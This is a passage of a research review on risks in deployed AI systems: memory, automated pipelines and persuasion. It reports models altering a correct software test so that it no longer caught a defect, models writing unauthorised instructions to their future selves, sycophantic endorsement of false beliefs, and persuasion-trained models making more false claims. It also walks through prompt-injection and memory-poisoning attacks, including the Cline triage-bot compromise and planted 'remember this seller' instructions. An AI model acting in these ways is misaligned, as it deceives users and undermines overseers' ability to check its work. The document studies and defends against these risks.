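An obvious safeguard is to inspect the notes for overly broad rules. Liang and colleagues used a model to rate 599 notes from the coding chores on a five-level scale, from permission to take one action once to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. The model rated 93% of the notes as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average.

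But the ratings predicted harm poorly. Notes in the three narrowest levels still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for notes in the broadest level. Comparisons between models suggest the same. Between 69% and 94% of each Claude model's notes stated a standing rule, yet Fable 5 rarely acted unsafely and Sonnet 4.6 usually did. Only 15% of GPT-5.6's notes stated a standing rule, and they still increased its unsafe actions in all four groups of tasks. A note's wording determines sc(m), but harm depends on where the model later applies the note, and an inspector can find that out only by giving the model a task.

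Keeping the transcript instead of notes avoids mistakes made in writing the notes, and it often helped. In one set of experiments, models spent ten sessions correctly updating software tests that had gone out of date. They then came to a correct test that had caught a real defect, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. When Sonnet 5 had its own notes, it altered the test in 82% of episodes so that the test no longer caught the defect. It did so in 3% of episodes without memory and in less than 1% with transcripts.

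However, transcripts did not always make models act more safely than notes did. When Sonnet 4.6 had to apply a batch of decisions that someone had marked as reviewed, one of which was harmful, it acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either transcripts or notes. Both Opus models did slightly worse with transcripts than with notes on these batches. Liang and colleagues do not know why.

These experiments show that notes can have these effects, but not how often they do. The conversations followed scripts, the experimenters chose tasks outside the scope of each note, and the note was usually the only thing in memory, whereas a real memory holds much more. Adding about 1,200 characters on unrelated topics such as gardening made almost no difference. With about 2,300 characters, Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%, mainly because it wrote fewer standing rules, but Opus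 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 showed no consistent improvement.

### Notes that outsiders try to plant

Outsiders can also try to write the note themselves. In February 2026, Microsoft described a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning, in which companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an added instruction, for example to remember the company as a trusted source. The instruction arrives as if the visitor had typed it, so a defence that separates the user's words from outside text may not detect it.

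Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found at least 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one of the businesses sold security products. Some used free tools that generate such buttons.

The report is good evidence that companies are trying this, but Microsoft did not count how many assistants saved the instruction, or how many later recommended the company because of it. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours that others had reported. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on poisoned advice is invented. Microsoft also sells tools for detecting these links, so it has an interest in presenting the threat as serious.

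*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested both missing steps under controlled conditions. In one of the 288 cases, an agent reads an imported file containing a rule that future summaries of a certain expense should name a different payment account. The experimenters then remove the file and start a new session, in which the user asks for an ordinary summary. The attack succeeds if the summary names the attacker's account. No money has to move, so an advisory model with persistent memory could fail in the same way.

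The experiment used two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two models from 2025. For rules that arrived in outside material, the results were:

| System and model | Stored the rule | Followed it, if stored | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

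The storage rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the user asked the agent in the first session to adopt a convention from the material, and the agent got a second request if it did not save the rule. Some files besides the memory also carried over between sessions, so memory may not explain every success.

A smaller test is more convincing on this point because it included a comparison without an attack, and only the memory carried over between sessions. Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 5.5, viewed a web page where text in a seller's picture asked it to remember the seller's product and rank it first in future. It saved this instruction to memory in 52.5% of cases. In a later session, it ranked the product first in 40% of all cases, compared with 2.5% after a picture without the instruction.

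Looking for odd behaviour would miss most of these attacks. In about 56% of the cases where an agent had stored the planted rule, it followed the rule while completing the user's task and behaving normally throughout. After four unrelated sessions, the share of all cases in which Claude Code followed the rule fell only from 35% to 30% with GPT-5, and from 25% to 20% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) likewise found that storing a planted instruction and acting on it are separate events, and that most of the defences it tested failed.

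A model can influence its own later work without a user or outsider being involved. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure that some models in training had put unauthorised instructions into summaries that they used to continue long tasks.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to record where each note came from. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that stores, with each memory, the agent that wrote it, the interface the agent used, the agent's trust level at the time, and every later change to the memory. An operator who discovers a bad source can then find everything it wrote.

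Judging a note by its wording is a weaker defence. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a system that infers trust from content gives a false statement a high score just because it sounds confident. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a content filter rejected none of 360 planted falsehoods, which were plainly worded and contained no instructions. When such falsehoods made up 1.2% of the stored material, the memory lost two thirds of its usefulness.

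Evidence is mixed on whether considering a note's origin protects against planted notes. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), which tested small models, considering origin cut the success rate of planted notes from about 80% to zero, although some attacks worked again when attackers forged the origin. But *Utility Under Attack* found that one memory system's built-in weight for origin worked no better than no defence. The results may differ because the first system pushed doubtful notes below a cut-off, while the second only added a term for origin to each note's score, so a doubtful but relevant note could still rank highly.

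Checking a note's origin also doesn't help when the user really did make the request. A note to skip confirmation may accurately record what the user asked for, but a later session can apply it more broadly than the user intended. Liang and colleagues suggest recording the task and occasion with each permission, and asking the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action, but they tested neither idea. Their results suggest that narrow wording alone would not be enough, and asking more questions would give people more approval prompts to click through.

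A third approach is to decide, for each question, which notes the model should see. In *What to Admit and How to Present*, Liu and Ding (2026) first had a model assess the notes found by a search. Software then removed the unsuitable ones, and the same model answered the question in a separate step. They tried two versions of this approach on 1,200 questions from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how models misuse accurate memories, such as by treating a user's belief that Einstein said a famous line about insanity as evidence of who said it.

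The two versions reduced failures overall by 6.7 and 8.8 percentage points. They also made the assistant less useful: it failed to apply an appropriate preference 7.6 and 5.3 points more often. The results for the better version show the trade-off:

| | All notes | Filtered notes | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 56.2% | 75.9% | 75.3% |
| Questions that need a preference answered correctly | 66.3% | 60.3% | 1.0% |
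| Misled by a note that contradicts the evidence | 91.7% | 84.0% | 0% |

Filtering removed all the damage the notes had done on factual questions, but it barely helped when a note contradicted evidence in front of the model. Turning memory off solved that problem but removed almost all the personalisation that memory exists to provide. Before the test, Liu and Ding had set a target of cutting failures by at least 10 points while losing no more than 3 points of accuracy on any task, and the better version missed both parts. One model produced all the answers in this test, so other models might do better or worse.

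The last remedy is to let users review the notes. Microsoft advises people to check what their assistant remembers and delete entries they do not recognise. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should stop developers from burying these controls in a settings menu. Users who check the notes could spot a planted one that names an unfamiliar company.

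Interviews suggest that many people won't check or correct what a model saves about them. One participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) said, "I don't really notice when AI does save stuff to memory", and another expected more controls to be overwhelming. People also want different controls. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one person wanted the system to ask before using a memory, while another wanted to mark entries as wrong or out of date. *What should AI forget?* (2026) points out that such controls leave users to correct the memory one entry at a time, and proposes leaving some kinds of information out of it by default.

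Even a careful reader would probably have kept many of the notes from *The Memory Trap*. For example, a student who had failed an exam really had asked for kindness, and an accurate note of that request would not reveal that the model was about to approve a wrong answer in mathematics.

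## When a program reads the answer: automated triage and feedback loops

A student can question a model's wrong verdict, but many replies go straight to a program that immediately acts on them, following rules someone wrote in advance.

Suppose the shop uses a language model to sort its incoming messages, a job called triage. A program prompts the model to label each message "refund", "delivery" or "other", and a rule moves the message to the matching queue. The rule only compares characters, so if it checks for the word "refund" anywhere in the model's reply, the reply "This is not a refund request" also sends the message to the refund queue.

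A script can also insert a reply into a command. For example, a model might suggest a file name for each complaint, and a script might paste that name into the command that saves the file. The software that runs the command treats certain punctuation marks as the end of one command and the start of the next. If the reply contains those marks, the software can run a command that the script's author never wrote, even though the model has no tools.

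A program can turn a model's score into a decision. Suppose a shop publishes only the customer reviews that a model scores at 7 or more out of 10. If 200 of 1,000 reviews score exactly 7, and a new version of the model scores each one a point lower, all 200 disappear from the site.

### Improper output handling

OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, calls the weakness in the file-name script *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. The category covers software that passes a model's output to other software without checking it properly. Anyone who can influence the model's input can influence its output, so unchecked output gives that person indirect access to whatever receives it. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a chatbot passes its reply unchecked to an extension that also has administrative functions, causing it to shut down for maintenance.

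This OWASP category covers how software handles a model's reply. OWASP treats overreliance on the reply's accuracy as a separate problem. A program can handle a reply correctly and still act on a wrong answer.

The 2026 edition of OWASP's list of ten risks moved improper output handling from fifth place to tenth, but widened the category to include chat windows that fetch outside images, the route EchoLeak used. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, a vote among practitioners determined three quarters of the ranking and 7,714 recorded incidents determined the rest. The two rankings differed most on misinformation, which was near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record. OWASP attributes this to wrong answers now often triggering actions.

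### The Cline release of February 2026

On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular AI coding tool. The intruder probably got in through an AI system that sorted the bug reports and requests users filed on the project's GitHub page.

Cline's developers had added the sorter on 21 December 2025. It used Anthropic's Claude to analyse and respond to each new issue. The sorter could do more than give advice. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* reports that it could run shell commands, read, write, edit and search files, fetch web pages and search the web. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by filing an issue.

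According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the sorter's own permissions on GitHub were narrow. It could read the project's code and write to issues, but it could not publish anything. The route from an issue to a release ran through other software:

1. The title of a stranger's issue went into the model's prompt, where the model could mistake it for an instruction.
2. The model could then run a command on the temporary machine that handled the issue.
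3. That machine shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that built Cline's nightly test version. A program on the machine could leave altered files there.
4. The nightly job loaded files from the cache and ran them. It also held the credentials for publishing Cline.
5. Those credentials worked for the ordinary release as well as the nightly one.
6. Developers' computers installed whatever appeared under Cline's name.

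Khan, a security researcher, tried the first two steps on a copy of the project, and Claude ran the planted command every time. Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, followed up three times without a useful answer, and published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the sorter within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong npm token (a password that software uses), and the page it used to check listed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

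The next day someone emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked everything. Six days later, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, the agent that PromptArmor had tested for leaks. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the security advisory, records that Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated the bad one at 11:30.

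*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the bad version had about 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. Neither Khan nor Cline says how many computers installed it. The number is probably lower, because security scanners and mirror sites also download packages, as they did with react-codeshift.

Likhith, who works for a company that sells protection against such attacks, describes OpenClaw as a lasting foothold for an intruder because it can run in the background with broad access. But Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the impact was low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script neither set up nor started its background service. The advisory also rates the severity as low. Plate's assessment fits the facts better, since the added script contained a single install command. However, the attacker could have used the same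 token to publish a version that stole passwords.

Nobody has proved that the intruder used the sorter. Khan found signs of tampering in nightly builds that failed between 31 January and 3 February, and thought the sorter was the most obvious way in, but wasn't sure. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also notes that there is no public confirmation of how the token was stolen.

### What a fixed list of answers can and cannot prevent

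If Cline's sorter had had no tools, and the program around it had accepted only "bug", "request" or "question", an issue title written by a stranger could have changed only that issue's label. A low-bandwidth oracle is limited to a list of safe answers in the same way, but here the reader is a program. A choice among three labels carries about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), too little to hold a command. Developers can lose this protection by adding a free-text field, such as a reason for the label, that another program later reads.

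Limiting the model to a fixed list of labels doesn't prevent harm from the rules attached to them. Suppose the shop adds the label "fraud", with a rule that closes the sender's account and cancels their open orders. A customer writes that their bank has warned them about fraud on their card, and asks whether an 80-dollar charge came from the shop. The model replies "fraud", which is on the list and is a fair description of the topic. The program then closes the customer's account and cancels their orders, although they were only asking for help.

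If the shop receives 2,000 honest messages a week and the model labels 0.5% of them "fraud", ten customers lose their accounts every week. If the rule instead moved those messages to the top of a clerk's queue, the clerk would spend a few minutes on each.

### Other checks between a reply and its effect

A program can also compare a reply with something the model did not write. A check that allows only 0 to 50 dollars rejects the refund limit of 500 dollars, even though it is a valid number. A refund of 45 dollars for a 20-dollar mug passes that check, so the program also has to look up the order. This works only where a reliable record exists, as it does for the shop's prices but not for what a customer meant by "fraud".

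For commands, OWASP recommends a similar separation. The programmer writes the command in advance with a slot for the reply, and the database treats whatever is in the slot as data, never as a command. This protects the shop's file-name script or a search by customer name. It doesn't help when the model writes the entire command, as in OWASP's scenario where a user asks a chat tool to delete every table in a database and the tool turns the request into a working query.

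Separate credentials limit the damage when the other checks fail. Cline's nightly and ordinary releases came from different jobs, but the nightly job's credentials could publish both. Khan recommends publishing nightly versions under a different package name and account, with credentials that work only there, and keeping shared caches out of any job that can publish. Cline has since removed the caches from its publishing jobs.

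A safer publishing method also gives little protection while the old one still works. Likhith reports that Cline's earlier releases came from an automated system that attached a signed record of where each one was built. Version 2.3.0 had no such record, but npm accepted it because the old token was still valid. A monitoring service flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Plate advises developers to switch off publishing by token altogether.

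These limits hold even when an outsider has fooled the model, a case that OWASP's 2026 list, like NIST, advises developers to plan for.

A delay before an irreversible step gives people time to notice a mistake. Likhith's company sells a check that blocks any package version less than two days old because, the company says, most such attacks are discovered within a day. The check would have blocked Cline 2.3.0, which was the current version for only eight hours, but not indexed-btree, which went unreported for months. The check also delays fixes. A developer who already had version 2.3.0 would have waited two days for the clean version.

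A delay also helps only if the program's action can still be undone afterward. The shop could hold a suspect customer's orders for a day and send an email asking about them, which an honest customer would answer. If the program cancels the orders at once and a clerk reviews the case the next day, it may already be too late for a birthday gift to arrive on time.

### Feedback loops

All these checks examine one reply at a time, so they can miss drift across a series of replies. Such drift can occur when a program uses the results of earlier replies to choose or shape later ones.

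Suppose the shop's software asks the model for two versions of an advertisement, shows each to some customers and keeps the one that gets more clicks. If the appeal of the drafts follows a bell curve, the better of two is on average 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard deviations above the mean. Now suppose that exaggerated drafts tend to get more clicks, with a correlation of 0.3. The winning drafts will then be more exaggerated than average by

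0.3 × 0.56 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations

If the software asks for two variations on the winner and repeats the process, the exaggeration can build up. After ten rounds it could reach about 1.7 standard deviations, if new drafts fully inherit the winner's style and vary as much as before. The software does the optimising by choosing which drafts to keep, even though nobody asked for exaggeration and the model may have no information about clicks.

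The model can also do part of this work if the software includes earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) describes a method in which a model improves its answers from numerical scores alone, with no instructions about what to change. The scores can come directly from the outside world, as click counts do.

In an experiment in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a language model repeatedly revised essays in response to an evaluator. The evaluator's scores rose while human readers' scores fell. The model's weights never changed, so the divergence came entirely from text fed back into the prompt.

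### Training on what an audience prefers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured what happens when developers also retrain a model on an audience's choices. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The model wrote two messages for each item. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, who each commented on the messages and picked one.

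El and Zou then trained the model on the messages the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used another model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for false claims and other harmful content.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False claims before training | False claims after training |
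|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's posts, which became more popular and contained less disinformation. The same happened with the other training method.

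The size of the effect is easy to overstate. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. With one post per article, that would be a rise from about 17 posts to 49. For Qwen's sales pitches, the rise would be from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose only 5.7%.

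Simulated customers may not behave like real ones, so El and Zou also asked people to choose between pitches from Llama before and after training. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. This supports the finding that training makes pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show how often real customers would reward a false claim.

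The steering here comes from the training objective. El and Zou rewarded only popularity, and gains in popularity sometimes came with false claims. This closely resembles performative prediction, since in both cases a model learns from reactions to its own output.

A fixed format would not have caught this, because a false sales pitch has the same form as a true one. El and Zou could see the change because they checked the content separately from the audience's votes. A developer could do the same and discard false drafts before the audience chooses. But if drafts survive only by passing an automated check, the loop will also favour false drafts that the check misses. The essay experiment revealed the problem because people also rated the essays, and their ratings did not influence the revisions.

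## Advice that people act on: trials of chatbot counsel and persuasion

El and Zou asked people which of two sales pitches they preferred, but did not find out what those people would buy. Someone who reads a model's advice may come to believe it, say they will follow it, or do something they would not otherwise have done, and one of these can happen without the others. A clerk may believe the shop's assistant about the 500-dollar limit but never meet a customer with a damaged order, or may doubt the figure and pay anyway to avoid an argument. Most research on how chatbots influence people has measured beliefs, because a survey can record them in minutes.

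### Three weeks after a chat with GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, asked people whether they had acted on a chatbot's advice. In July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to nine groups and had them talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth, the control group, discussed a hobby. About 95% of the participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

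By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The model also gave the hobby group advice, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, so the trial had no group that received none. The researchers prompted the model differently for each of the eight advice groups. Telling it to be especially safe or to give concrete suggestions made no clear difference to how many people followed the advice, but giving it personal information about the participant raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%.

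All these figures come from participants' own reports, which nobody checked. Some participants may have misremembered what they did, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. If both groups exaggerated equally, the gap of 16 percentage points between them could still be about right while the 75.6% was much too high.

Even a perfectly accurate report would not measure the effect of the advice. Suppose the model advises 100 people to exercise more and 75 of them do. If 50 would have done so anyway, because the problem was already on their minds, the advice changed what 25 people did. The trial cannot show how many people would have acted anyway, because it had no group that described a personal problem and got no advice. People followed advice more often if they had found it surprising, which hints that they were not just doing what they had already planned. But the researchers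 did not control how surprising the advice was, so something else may explain the link.

Participants followed advice with serious consequences more than 60% of the time, about as often as they followed minor advice. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a sign that people do not adjust their reliance on a model to the risk. The trial only weakly supports this, because a second model screened every reply and replaced the harmful ones. About 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful, and 22 participants would have seen at least one without the filter. Nearly all of the serious advice was sound, so following it may have been reasonable. The trial does not show whether participants would have rejected bad advice.

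Discussing a personal problem did not improve well-being more than discussing a hobby. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the second survey. People who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who had not, whether the advice was about a problem or a hobby. The study tested only one short conversation and measured well-being with questionnaires on mood, sleep and symptoms. Three weeks may also be too short for some benefits to appear, since someone who applied for a better job on the model's advice might not yet have had an interview.

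### Nine minutes of political argument

In the advice trial, the model could suggest almost anything. Persuasion experiments fix the model's position in advance, which makes the size of the effect easier to measure. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest, with 76,977 UK adults, and published it in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They instructed 19 models to argue for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments measured beliefs and did not record votes or any other action.

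The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points in a typical condition. Talking to GPT-4o had a 41% larger effect than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for the newer GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

People's views of well-known candidates may be harder to change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* on the 2024 US presidential election. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

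Hackenburg and colleagues tested what makes a model more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the participant, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4. Prompts mattered more. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

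Training aimed at persuasion also made models more persuasive, by up to 51%. The most successful method used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. The first model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

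These gains came with a loss of accuracy. Fact-checking by another model, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. The rate was lower for the most persuasive combinations. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a system that combined the most persuasive features would do:

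| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The last row is the product of the two above it. Someone who talked to the most persuasive system would hear roughly seven times as many false claims, mainly because that system made many more claims overall.

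The false claims look like a by-product of this style of argument. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also didn't ask for inaccuracy when they trained for persuasion, so the training objective itself most likely pushed the models toward it. Ordinary updates can have similar effects. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

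Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, acknowledge that the effect could be limited in real life, because few people may want to argue about politics with a chatbot for nine minutes.

### Signing a petition

The next experiments from much the same team measured actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 UK adults talked to a model about one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. The model was instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

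People who had talked to a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group that had discussed a neutral topic. In a second study, with new strategies and some newer models, the difference was 19.7 points. In the first study, people who had talked to a persuasive model also gave the organisation more of their bonus payment, but only about 8 pence more on average.

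The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between effects on opinions and on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first study, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These tests are weak because they have so few data points. With 15, a true correlation of about 0.5 could still produce a result like the first, and with eight, almost any value is possible. A direct comparison of strategies is more convincing. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies.

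A likely reason is that the conversations changed the opinions of people who disagreed and the actions of people who already agreed. Someone who has always disliked nuclear weapons can't become much more opposed to them, but may never have got round to signing anything. A study that measured only beliefs would record almost no effect on that person, even if the conversation led them to sign.

Signing a petition is free and takes a minute, so the result may not hold for harder decisions. Choosing a book is also a small decision. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people picked one of several books. If they had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. The actual share ranged from 22.4% to 61.1%, depending on the experimental condition.

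### Where advice becomes manipulation

Few people would call it manipulation when a friend talks someone into seeing a doctor, even though the friend has changed what that person does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can weigh. Manipulation deliberately gets around the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. By this definition, it is manipulation to use false urgency to push someone into a good decision, but not to give honest advice that turns out to be wrong.

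The study separates harm from the process and harm from the outcome. The process harms people by undermining their ability to decide for themselves, even if it fails. The outcome harms them if they then believe or do something against their own interests.

The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using their own company's model, Gemini 3 Pro. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. The researchers instructed it not to deceive in one condition and to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear, in the other. A control group read one-sided information cards.

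The researchers then recorded what participants believed, what they intended to do (such as sign a petition or consult a financial adviser) and whether they chose to give up part of a bonus to donate it, invest it or try the supplement. Participants learned only afterwards that the charities, funds and supplements were invented.

| Subject | Beliefs | Intention | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More change than with cards | More willing than with cards | No clear difference |
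| Investment | More change than with cards | No clear difference | More willing than with cards |
| Health | Mixed | No clear difference | No clear difference |

No subject area showed an effect on all three outcomes. In the health experiments, the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a belief that participants already held. Results also varied by country, and India differed the most. A developer that tested only political persuasion in Britain would learn little about how the same model affects investment decisions in India.

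The model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies on public policy when instructed to and in 8.8% when not, but it was no more successful on that subject with the instructions than without them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. How often a model uses manipulative techniques is therefore a poor predictor of whether people will follow its advice.

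The count also does not measure whether the model was open about its goal, which rational persuasion requires by definition. The model hid its goal in both conditions, so a reply could use none of the listed techniques and still not be rational persuasion. The experiment therefore does not show how well an adviser would do if it admitted which option it was promoting.

The word "deliberately" is also hard to apply to a model. In the *Science* experiments, software picked whichever reply was most likely to persuade, which made the replies slightly less accurate. Nobody intended that, and the model that wrote the drafts may have had no goal at all, but the false claims mislead people just as much as deliberate ones would.

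If people weigh reasons, as the definition of rational persuasion assumes, poor reasons should persuade them less. Studies of moral dilemmas disagree on whether they do. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the model's advice influenced people whether or not it came with an argument. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), recommendations with reasons influenced people about as much as pressure from other people did, and recommendations without reasons had less effect. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment, in which few people adopted badly justified moral advice. The first two studies measured judgments about what is right, which people can change without consequence.

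### Handing over decisions to Claude

Experiments can show that a conversation caused an effect, but their participants are doing a task for pay. Records of real use show people talking to chatbots for their own reasons, though they are weaker evidence of cause. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, other models read the conversations and the researchers looked at statistics and summaries.

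The study looks for what it calls situational disempowerment, meaning that a person ends up with false beliefs about their situation, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that go against their values. The definition excludes some kinds of reliance, such as deferring to a doctor or losing the ability to navigate by the stars because a phone has GPS.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A user's actions had this potential when the user handed important personal decisions to the model. In some conversations, people repeatedly asked what to text a romantic partner, and Claude supplied the exact wording, including emojis, and said how many hours to wait before sending it.

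Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might have badly distorted someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. Typically Claude emphatically agreed with a false belief the user brought, and it seldom invented the falsehood itself. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

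The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found signs of harm involving people's actions in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270. Some people reported sending a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it, and one summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of harm involving false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. Some of these people had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, and most of them still believed it.

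Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as probably a lower bound, because people who regret a message may never return to the conversation to mention it. They are right about undetected cases, but researchers cannot tell from a log what would have happened without the model. Someone who already believed that their neighbours were spying on them might have confronted them anyway, and someone going through a painful breakup might have written an equally regrettable message themselves. Claude could therefore have caused more or fewer harmful actions than the study detected. The researchers could also examine only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed any influence that builds up over months.

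The classifications are uncertain too. The grading model came within one level of a human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A grader that rated every case "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases, so it could score just as well on a set with few of them.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for the model to take over their decisions. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would unintentionally reward it for doing so. Such conversations also became more common in user-submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, but a change in which users gave feedback may explain the increase.

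### The person who decides what the system may do

None of these studies tested operators, the people who run an AI system and decide what it is allowed to do. In the shop, the operator is the manager who chooses whether a clerk reviews each refund or a script pays it automatically. Advice that persuades the manager changes every refund, not just the one a clerk is reviewing.

Suppose 100 shops use the same assistant, and 30 of their managers would remove the clerk's review within a year whatever the assistant said. If its answers about its own reliability raised that number to 50, a change about as large as in the second petition study, 20 more shops would pay refunds without review. At 40 damaged orders a week per shop, that is 800 orders a week. This could happen even if the assistant had no such goal, for example if a manager asked how often it gets the limit wrong and it understated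 its error rate. The oracle that talks its keepers into releasing it is the extreme case of an AI weakening oversight through its answers.

It is unclear how far results from the public apply to trained managers. They know the business, can check the assistant's record, and have to answer to others for a bad decision. They can also take weeks over a choice that matters far more to them than a petition. This should make them harder to sway than people in a paid survey.

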